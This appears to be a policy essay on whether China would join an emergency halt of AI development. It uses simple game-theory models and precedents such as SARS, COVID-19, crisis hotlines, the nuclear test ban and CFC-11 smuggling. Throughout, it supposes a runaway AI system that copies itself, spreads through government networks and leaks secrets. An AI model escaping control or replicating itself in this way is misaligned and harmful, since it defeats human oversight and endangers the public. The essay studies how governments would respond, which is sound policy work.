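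China Daily reported that in early October DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash was third. The ranking overstates their popularity, because most people who use Anthropic's Claude don't go through OpenRouter. Popularity has brought in little money so far. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic.

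If American companies shut down their services in an emergency, customers would look for a replacement, and Chinese open-weight models would be the obvious choice. China could win a large share of the market in days if it didn't halt. It would gain some of that share even if it did, because copies of its models on foreign servers would keep running.

### A simple model of the choice

A simple algebraic model shows how these facts fit together. It treats China as a single decision-maker that compares average outcomes, which no real government does, and all its numbers are invented for illustration.

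Suppose that the United States has halted and China must decide whether to do the same. Four quantities matter:

- G is what China would gain by continuing while American companies stood still.
- F is what it would lose by halting, because a halt would freeze a gap in which China trails.
- C is what a catastrophe would cost China.
- p is the chance that continuing alone brings the catastrophe about.

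If China continues, it gains G with probability 1 − p and loses C with probability p. If it halts, it loses F for certain. Halting is better when

−F > (1 − p)G − pC, or p > (G + F) ÷ (G + C).

With G = 10, F = 5 and C = 100, the threshold is 15 ÷ 110, or about 14%. A Chinese government that put the danger at 20% would halt, and one that put it at 10% would continue.

Now suppose that the United States continues. If China halts anyway, it falls further behind, at a cost of L, and some risk remains because American systems are still running. Call the remaining risk q, and the risk when both countries continue r. Halting then costs China qC + (1 − q)L on average, while continuing costs rC. Halting is better only when

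r − q > (1 − q)L ÷ C.

With L = 10 and q = 20%, the right-hand side is 0.8 × 10 ÷ 100, or 8 percentage points. China's halt would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk from at least 28% to 20%. If the runaway system were American and the Americans refused to stop it, switching off Chinese models would barely reduce the risk, so China would have almost no reason to halt alone.

The table gives China's average result in each case when p is 15%, q is 20% and r is 25%.

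| | US halts | US continues |
|---|---|---|
| China halts | −5 | −28 |
| China continues | −6.5 | −25 |

With these numbers, China does best by copying the United States. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side is willing to cooperate if it is sure that the other will. If p is 10%, the bottom-left figure rises to −1, and China does best by continuing whatever the United States does. Yet China would still prefer both countries halting (−5) to both continuing (−25). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side acting in its own interest leaves both worse off.

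### Trust, verification and beliefs about the danger

In the assurance game, China's choice depends on how likely it thinks the United States is to keep its word. With the numbers in the table, halting gains China 1.5 if the United States also stops and loses it 3 if the United States secretly carries on. China should therefore halt only if it is more than 67% confident that the United States will stop. It would need less confidence if the danger were clearer. If p were 20% and nothing else changed, 30% would be enough.

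Verification would help in the assurance game by giving China grounds for confidence, and in the prisoner's dilemma by making cheating riskier for China itself. Suppose p is again 10% and the United States would restart its own systems if it caught China cheating. Halting then becomes China's better choice once the chance of being caught exceeds 4 ÷ 24, or about 17%, so inspectors would not need to find every hidden data centre.

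Chinese leaders might not take seriously an American threat to punish China by switching halted AI systems back on. If American officials believed that the systems were dangerous, restarting them would put Americans at risk too. A threat to tighten export controls would be easier to believe, but the United States has already imposed many of the controls it could threaten.

Chinese leaders would weigh only the risk that they themselves see. If American officials put the danger at 30% and Chinese officials put it at 5%, better inspections would do little to persuade China to stop, because it would not see enough reason to. Chinese leaders would also need to know that the Americans were frightened, since a government that was not really worried would probably restart quietly. Shared tests for dangerous AI behaviour, which the two countries still lack, would help with both problems.

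### How long the halt would last

The 14% threshold applies to a halt long enough to affect the competition between the two countries. China would lose far less from a three-day halt. If G were 0.2 and F 0.1, the threshold would be 0.3 ÷ 100.2, or about 0.3%. p would then cover only the danger of running the systems for those three days, but in a real emergency even that would probably be well above 0.3%.

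Chinese leaders might not believe that the halt would end after three days. If they saw a one-in-five chance of it becoming permanent, and G and F kept their original values, the threshold would rise about tenfold, to 3%. A fixed end date that either side could extend only with the other's consent would therefore be quite valuable to China. It could also be dangerous, because the halt might expire before anyone had found all the copies of the runaway system.

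### Does being behind make China more or less willing?

Many people assume that a country behind in AI will refuse to stop developing it. A halt would keep China in second place, which was the main Chinese objection to the American slowdown proposals of September 2026. Being behind also makes cheating more tempting, because cheating could let China catch up, while the leader could only extend its lead. If Chinese developers are six months behind and the Americans stop, six months of secret work would bring them level.

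But China might fall much further behind if nobody stops. Epoch AI examined three ways companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the output of the leaders' models. It concluded that training on the leaders' output reduces the compute needed by perhaps several times, but probably not ten, and that the other two approaches help the leaders about as much as their followers. Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

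American companies can also run more copies of better models to speed up their research. Epoch AI thought in April that this effect was still small but would probably grow within a few years, and could widen the gap even if the difference in compute stayed the same.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that China is six months behind the United States and that AI doubles the speed of American research but not of Chinese research. In a year, the Americans would do two years of work at today's pace, while the Chinese would do one. China would then be 18 months of work behind, measured at today's pace.

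If Chinese leaders expected this, they might prefer a joint halt to a continued race even if nobody had lost control of an AI system. A long halt might also give Chinese chip-makers time to catch up, unless it also restricted chip research, as the MIRI draft agreement would.

Fear of being left behind gives China a reason to seek an agreement that binds the United States, but not to keep it once American companies have stopped, because China could then catch up. A Chinese government might therefore sincerely ask for a joint halt and still be tempted to break it. For the same reason, American officials would probably insist on inspections, however friendly the request.

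Chinese leaders' beliefs about how far behind they are could matter more than the actual gap. If they accept Zhang's estimate of two to three months, they may think China is about to catch up and see a halt as badly timed. Stopping the Americans would be worth more to them if they accept Tang's view. Chinese officials and state media have reason to emphasise how quickly China is catching up, so their statements are poor evidence of what the leaders think in private.

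### What the Party would fear

The state security chief's warning in September suggests that the Party's survival would weigh heavily in the decision. An AI system that spread through government networks, leaked state secrets or organised people outside the Party's control could threaten its rule without killing anyone. In the model, this threat increases C and so lowers the level of risk at which halting is worthwhile.

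The Chinese Communist Party relies on AI for censorship and surveillance, which could make a halt harder for it to accept. It would not want to lose those systems during a crisis that might cause unrest, although older models could handle many of the same tasks. It would also dislike having foreign inspectors in data centres that hold sensitive information. American officials would probably have more success asking China to prove remotely that its chips were off, for example with power measurements, than asking to send inspectors.

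Leaders would also think about blame. If Xi shut down China's AI industry at Washington's request and the alarm turned out to be false, he would have damaged the economy and appeared to take orders from a rival. If he ignored a warning and nothing happened, few people would know. These incentives favour waiting for more evidence, but the delay could be fatal if an AI system were copying itself.

### The fear of a trick

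The November export controls give Chinese officials more reason to suspect that an American warning is a trick to stall their developers.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose continuing carries a 40% risk of catastrophe if the warning is true and no risk if it is false. With the 14% threshold, China should halt if it thinks the warning is more than 34% likely to be true.

American officials could make their warning easier to believe by shutting down their own systems first. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, and its companies earn far more from AI, so a complete American shutdown would be a very expensive trick. Suppose that Chinese officials at first thought the warning only 20% likely to be true. Suppose also that they expected the United States to shut down its own industry 80% of the time if the warning were true, and 10% of the time if it were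 false. Once they saw the shutdown, they should think the warning

(0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.16 ÷ 0.24, or about 67% likely to be true.

Chinese leaders would need to verify a US halt themselves. They could quickly tell whether ChatGPT and Claude had stopped answering, but not whether the companies had also stopped training new models in private. The United States would give up much less by halting only public services, so Chinese leaders would have less reason to find such a halt convincing.

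### Deterrence by sabotage

China might also halt to avoid being attacked. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the major powers may soon deter each other from building the most dangerous AI systems. They call the theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

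Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government has reason to fear a rival's AI project because the project might give the rival overwhelming power or escape the rival's control. Either outcome would be intolerable, so the government would try to stop it. It could secretly sabotage the project, openly attack it over computer networks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A rival that expects this has little to gain from starting such a project, so it holds back. The researchers say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not recommending attacks.

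*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI paper, suggests that such a standoff may be the default if governments agree on nothing else. It would suit China in some ways, because China could hold back a stronger rival without a treaty, inspectors or trust, and the United States has far more data centres to attack.

In the payoff model, the threat of sabotage makes continuing alone less attractive. Suppose the United States would probably notice if China continued, and sabotage would stop the Chinese systems before they caused a catastrophe. If sabotaged, China would lose 15, which is the 5 it would have lost by halting plus 10 in damage. With a 50% chance of sabotage, the risk of catastrophe above which China does better by halting would fall from 14% to about 5%. If the chance of sabotage were above 60%, China would do better by halting even if it saw no danger in its own systems.

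The main objection is that such deterrence could easily lead to war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that well-funded projects, perhaps with state backing, might learn to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage. Each side could then enforce the rule only by threatening missile strikes, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and neither could be sure how the other would respond to a strike on its territory.

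Deterrence also requires each government to see what the other is building, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes. Nuclear missiles are either launched or not, but an AI project has no obvious point at which it becomes intolerable. A government that misjudged its rival's progress might attack a harmless project or act too late against a dangerous one.

The threat of sabotage could make a halt harder in an emergency. To prove that its chips were off, China would have to tell the Americans where they were, and the Americans could use that information to bomb them. Chinese officials might also mistake the first signs of a runaway system for an American attack, or suspect that an American warning was a cover for one. If they retaliated, each government would be busy defending its networks against the other while the system spread.

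## How China behaved in earlier emergencies and agreements

A halt would require Chinese officials to warn other countries, answer urgent calls, stop a dangerous activity, and keep it stopped under outside monitoring. China has faced each of these demands before, though never over AI. It has usually been slow to warn and reluctant to answer calls. It has a better record of stopping dangerous activities, especially where foreigners could check that it had.

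### SARS, 2002–03

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a deadly pneumonia caused by a new virus, broke out in Guangdong province in mid-November 2002. That month, the World Health Organization (WHO) heard informal reports of a serious outbreak there and asked Chinese authorities about them. They replied that influenza activity was normal, according to *Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2004), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. China had no legal duty to say more, because international rules then required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

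The warning also moved slowly inside China. The Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004) describes an investigation report that experts finished on 27 January and marked "top secret", so only the province's top health officials could open it. None of them was available for three days. The officials then sent hospitals a bulletin, but it arrived while most health workers were on holiday for Chinese New Year.

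China's health ministry reported 305 cases and five deaths on 11 February, according to a WHO chronology (2003). Three days later, WHO's *Acute respiratory syndrome* (2003) repeated the ministry's assurance that the outbreak was coming under control. The following week, an infected doctor from Guangdong stayed at a Hong Kong hotel, and people who caught the virus there took it to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

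WHO experts came to China in late March but waited eight days for permission to enter Guangdong, and another week to inspect military hospitals in Beijing. The army ran 16 of the capital's 175 hospitals and withheld those hospitals' SARS figures from the health ministry until mid-April. That is a bad sign for an AI halt, which would require the armed forces to tell civilian officials what military computers were doing.

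The policy then changed within days. A retired army surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, accused the health minister of lying, and *Time* magazine published the accusation on 9 April. On 17 April the Politburo's Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership, warned officials against hiding cases. Three days later the health minister and the mayor of Beijing lost their jobs. By 7 May the authorities had quarantined 18,000 people in Beijing, and by late June they had the disease under control.

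The Institute of Medicine gives several reasons for the delay. Local officials hid bad news to protect their careers, and nobody wanted a scandal before the national legislature met in March. The health ministry was also too weak to give orders to provinces or the army. Even a State Council meeting on 2 April had little effect on lower officials, who acted only after the Party leadership spoke. A nationwide AI halt would likewise need an order from the Party leadership.

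One-party rule does not fully explain the secrecy. GAO notes that Vietnam, also a communist state, cooperated with WHO early, which may have made its outbreak less severe.

### COVID-19, 2019–20

Governments rewrote the international health rules after SARS. Since 2007, a state has had to notify WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international health emergency. China also built an online system for hospitals to report suspected cases directly to Beijing. In 2013, when a new bird flu called H7N9 infected people in and around Shanghai, China notified WHO and released the virus's genetic sequence on the same day, soon after identifying it.

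China did worse in December 2019. WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December from a public bulletin by the city's health commission and from news reports, according to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021). Chinese officials first briefed WHO on 3 January.

At the start of the COVID-19 outbreak, Chinese scientists sequenced the virus quickly, but officials held back their results. The Los Angeles Times' *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), an Associated Press investigation, found that a Wuhan laboratory had fully sequenced the virus by 2 January. The National Health Commission forbade laboratories to publish without permission. On 11 January a Shanghai scientist, Zhang Yongzhen, published the sequence anyway, and state laboratories released theirs the next day. WHO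 waited at least two more weeks for detailed data on patients. ABC News' *Toxic* reports that as early as 6 January, health officials in Beijing closed the laboratory of a scientist who had sequenced the virus.

Chinese data compiled later suggest that the outbreak grew by a factor of 100 to 200 between 2 and 30 January. If it grew at a steady rate, then over the nine days from 2 to 11 January it multiplied by between

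100^(9/28) ≈ 4.4 and 200^(9/28) ≈ 5.5.

Software can copy itself much faster than a virus can infect people, so a delay of nine hours in an AI emergency might do as much harm as a longer delay in an outbreak.

WHO officials complained privately that China was stalling while technically meeting its legal obligations. A government could do the same with an AI alert channel by sending a prompt notice that contained almost no useful information.

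| Step | SARS | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| First case the authorities reported | 16 November 2002 | 12 December 2019 |
| First official report or briefing to WHO | 11 February 2003 (87 days) | 3 January 2020 (22 days) |
| Full mobilisation | 17 April 2003 (152 days) | 23 January 2020 (42 days) |

China was therefore much faster the second time, though still far too slow for an AI emergency. Once its leaders were convinced of the danger, they acted quickly and at great expense. On 20 January officials publicly confirmed that the virus spread between people, and three days later they locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million.

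The Independent Panel blamed the international alert system as well as China. It found that some reporting rules were too vague and that most countries did not respond adequately after WHO declared an emergency on 30 January. But its interim report, quoted in The Week's *International panel slams WHO, China for acting on COVID-19 pandemic too slowly* (2021), concluded that local and national authorities in China could have acted more forcefully in January.

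China has continued to withhold evidence about the origins of COVID-19. WHO asked it for hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about the city's laboratories. By June 2025, China had shared none of this, according to WHO (2025). The National Health Commission rejected part of the report by WHO's advisers and complained of manipulation by "certain countries and individuals", according to CGTN's *China's NHC denies part of WHO panel's assessment on COVID-19 origins* (2025). After an AI accident, foreign experts would want similar evidence, such as the model's logs, to learn whether other systems had the same flaw.

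The Soviet Union behaved much the same way after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. It announced the accident about 68 hours later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. The Soviet and Chinese governments both hesitated to admit a failure at home and said more once people outside the government had exposed it.

### Unanswered calls

On Sunday 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter jet collided with an American spy plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed at a Chinese base without permission. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, tried to reach the foreign ministry at about 8 a.m. and found nobody there, according to the oral history published by ADST (2016), an association of American diplomats. He recalled that the ministry was not accepting calls.

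After an American EP-3 and a Chinese plane collided in 2001, China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days (The Wire China, 2026). Each side blamed the other's pilot. According to the Hoover Institution, American officials said their plane was too slow and heavy to have made the manoeuvre that China described. The crisis ended after Ambassador Prueher wrote to China's foreign minister that the United States was "very sorry" for the loss of the Chinese pilot, without accepting blame for the collision (*Amb. Prueher to Foreign Minister Tang (EP-3 Incident), 2001*).

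The American and Chinese militaries agreed on a hotline in 2008, but it is slow by design. According to The Independent, one capital asks the other for a call between senior officials, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond. In March 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. A former Pentagon adviser said that when the Americans called, the telephone "just rang". Fortune (2023) reports that officials spoke roughly 24 hours later.

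David Sedney, who negotiated the hotline for the Pentagon, told the same reporters that Chinese staff answered test calls and holiday greetings. When the subject was sensitive, they promised to call back once their leaders were ready, and "nothing would happen". The staff had no authority to discuss anything important. A successful test of the AI alert channel would therefore be poor evidence that anyone would give a substantive answer in an emergency.

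In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, and its defence secretary asked to speak to China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe. Wei refused because the Americans had "failed to create a proper atmosphere", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*. His refusal was deliberate, which makes it more worrying than a failure to answer the phone.

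China also suspends regular talks to show displeasure. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, it cancelled talks between military commanders, defence policy officials and naval safety experts. Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military talks 15 months later, and the two countries' defence chiefs spoke in April 2024 (Robertson, 2024, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*). In July 2024 China suspended the nuclear arms control talks after a single round. By September 2026 the Trump administration was holding quiet talks with China about its nuclear arsenal, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026).

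American officials tend to think such talks matter most when relations are bad, while Chinese officials tend to treat them as part of a good relationship and break them off when relations worsen. Many analysts also say Beijing worries that reliable crisis channels would encourage the United States to take more risks with its ships and aircraft near China. Chinese officials may also need time to agree on what to say.

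The Soviet Union, by contrast, used its hotline with Washington during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. The Soviet premier sent the first message on the morning the fighting began, and the two governments exchanged about 20 messages within a week. So not every rival of the United States refuses to talk during a crisis.

But China does not always do this either. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP, 2019) credits Chinese openness and regular communication with helping to calm the 1996 crisis over Taiwan. It also faults the United States for responding slowly and inadequately after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

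Military contacts have since improved. Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two sides were discussing ways to improve their communication channels, according to The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026). Officers from both countries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss safety at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). China did not cancel the meeting, even though the Commerce Department had announced its new chip restrictions two days before it began. That is mildly encouraging, although officers have time to prepare for a scheduled meeting, unlike an unexpected call.

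### The end of nuclear testing

China carried out its last acknowledged nuclear test on 29 July 1996 and began a moratorium the next day. China and the United States both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, on 24 September, the day it opened for signature.

This case resembles an AI halt in one important way, because China accepted the ban even though it was far behind. It had carried out 45 nuclear tests, against more than 1,000 by the United States, so the ban preserved the American lead in test data, much as a halt would preserve the American lead in AI.

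China was slow to stop testing nuclear weapons, however. It carried out seven more tests after the United States stopped in 1992, apparently to finish designing smaller warheads. An emergency halt of AI would be nearly worthless if Chinese companies asked to finish their current training runs before joining it.

China also gave up less than it might seem, because the moratorium made it harder to develop new warhead designs but did not stop China from building more of the weapons it already had. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China now has about 600 warheads, with more in production.

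In the negotiations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, China wanted inspections to be difficult to approve. Under the treaty, at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council must approve each one. No inspections can take place yet because the treaty has not entered into force. China has not ratified it, and neither has the United States, whose Senate voted it down in 1999.

American officials now doubt that China has kept its promise. In February 2026 one of them accused China of carrying out a secret test in June 2020 and muffling the shock waves. A country can muffle them by setting off the explosion inside a large underground cavity, which is called "decoupling". China denied the charge. The organisation that runs the treaty's worldwide detector network said it had recorded nothing that matched a nuclear test, but the network reliably detects only explosions equivalent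 to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Rombach and Wirth treat the accusation as unconfirmed in *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*, written for the German research institute SWP.

On 30 September the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). The blast, in a tunnel, imitated a decoupled nuclear test, according to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026). Chinese state media present the moratorium as a success. *Holding the line* (2026), an opinion article in China Daily, praises the moratorium's 30 years of "restraint, reliability, and responsibility".

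If the accusation is false, China has kept a promise that required sacrifice for 30 years without any inspections on its territory. If it is true, China broke the promise only where others could not easily check. In an AI halt, the same behaviour would mean shutting the large data centres while secretly running the small ones.

The Soviet halt to nuclear testing shows why it matters that others stop too. The Soviet Union stopped testing on its own in August 1985 and invited the United States to join. The Americans kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. China's moratorium has lasted much longer, probably in part because the other major nuclear powers also stopped.

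### The banned refrigerant

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used in refrigeration and insulating foam until scientists found that it destroys the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required production to end worldwide by 2010. In 2018 a team led by American government scientists reported that annual global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly 25%, since 2012. The increase almost certainly came from illegal production.

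Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of the increase using measurements from two monitoring stations, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. The stations recorded spikes in CFC-11 when the wind blew from certain directions. The researchers explained in Dialogue Earth that they used weather data to simulate how plumes of pollution travel and work out where the gas must have come from. They estimated that emissions from eastern China were 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000. The increase from eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise, and most of it came from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

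The stations could detect the gas but could not identify who was making it. According to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, environmental investigators and journalists had reported that Chinese foam manufacturers were using CFC-11, and Chinese authorities had recently found and closed some illegal production sites. The usual explanation is that CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal substitutes and that local inspectors missed or ignored small factories. There is no good evidence that the central government approved of the trade.

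Emissions then fell quickly. Scientists using the same two stations later estimated that eastern China emitted 5,000 tonnes in 2019, give or take 1,000. That was about 10,000 tonnes less than it had emitted annually in 2014–2017. The average in 2008–2012 was 7,200 tonnes a year.

The illegal trade went on for about five years before foreign scientists published evidence of it, and ended within roughly two years after that. China had its own reasons to enforce its laws, and closed some factories before the researchers traced the gas to particular provinces. But the foreign measurements made the problem hard to deny and gave other governments a way to confirm that the trade had stopped. The case shows, as does the Bitcoin mining that continued after the 2021 ban, that Beijing can sincerely order a stop and still fail to make everyone obey.

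### How closely the cases resemble a halt

| Case | Could China see the danger for itself? | Did acting cost a strategic asset? | Could other countries check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS and COVID-19 | Yes, in its own hospitals | No, but it hurt the economy and the Party's image | Partly, once cases appeared abroad |
| Crisis calls | Yes | No | Yes, a caller knows if nobody answers |
| Nuclear testing | Yes, but there was no emergency | Yes, the ability to test new designs | Yes, except for very small or muffled tests |
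| CFC-11 | Only with instruments | No | Yes, from neighbouring countries |

The danger in an AI emergency might be much less visible than a hospital full of patients. In 2003 and 2020, China's leaders acted decisively after disease had spread and their own doctors could describe it. If a runaway AI system had damaged Chinese networks, the leaders might react as they did in Wuhan. If the only sign was strange behaviour in an American laboratory, the crisis calls of 2001, 2009 and 2023 would be a better guide, and they suggest the first call might bring no useful answer for a day or more.

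Nuclear testing is the only one of these cases in which China gave up something strategically valuable. It did so over four years, after completing the tests it most wanted, and it could keep its existing weapons. An AI halt, by contrast, would switch off the systems themselves. But it might last only days, whereas China's testing moratorium had no end date.

CFC-11 is the most hopeful precedent for checking compliance, but that check relied on gas drifting to South Korea, and computing releases no similar gas. Other countries could probably tell whether the largest data centres were still running, but would have more trouble with small ones, as they do with small nuclear tests.

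None of these cases involved China stopping a strategically valuable activity within days because a foreign government asked it to. China locked down Wuhan as quickly as an emergency halt would require, but it did so after a warning from its own experts. It took years to accept the test ban, which other countries had requested.
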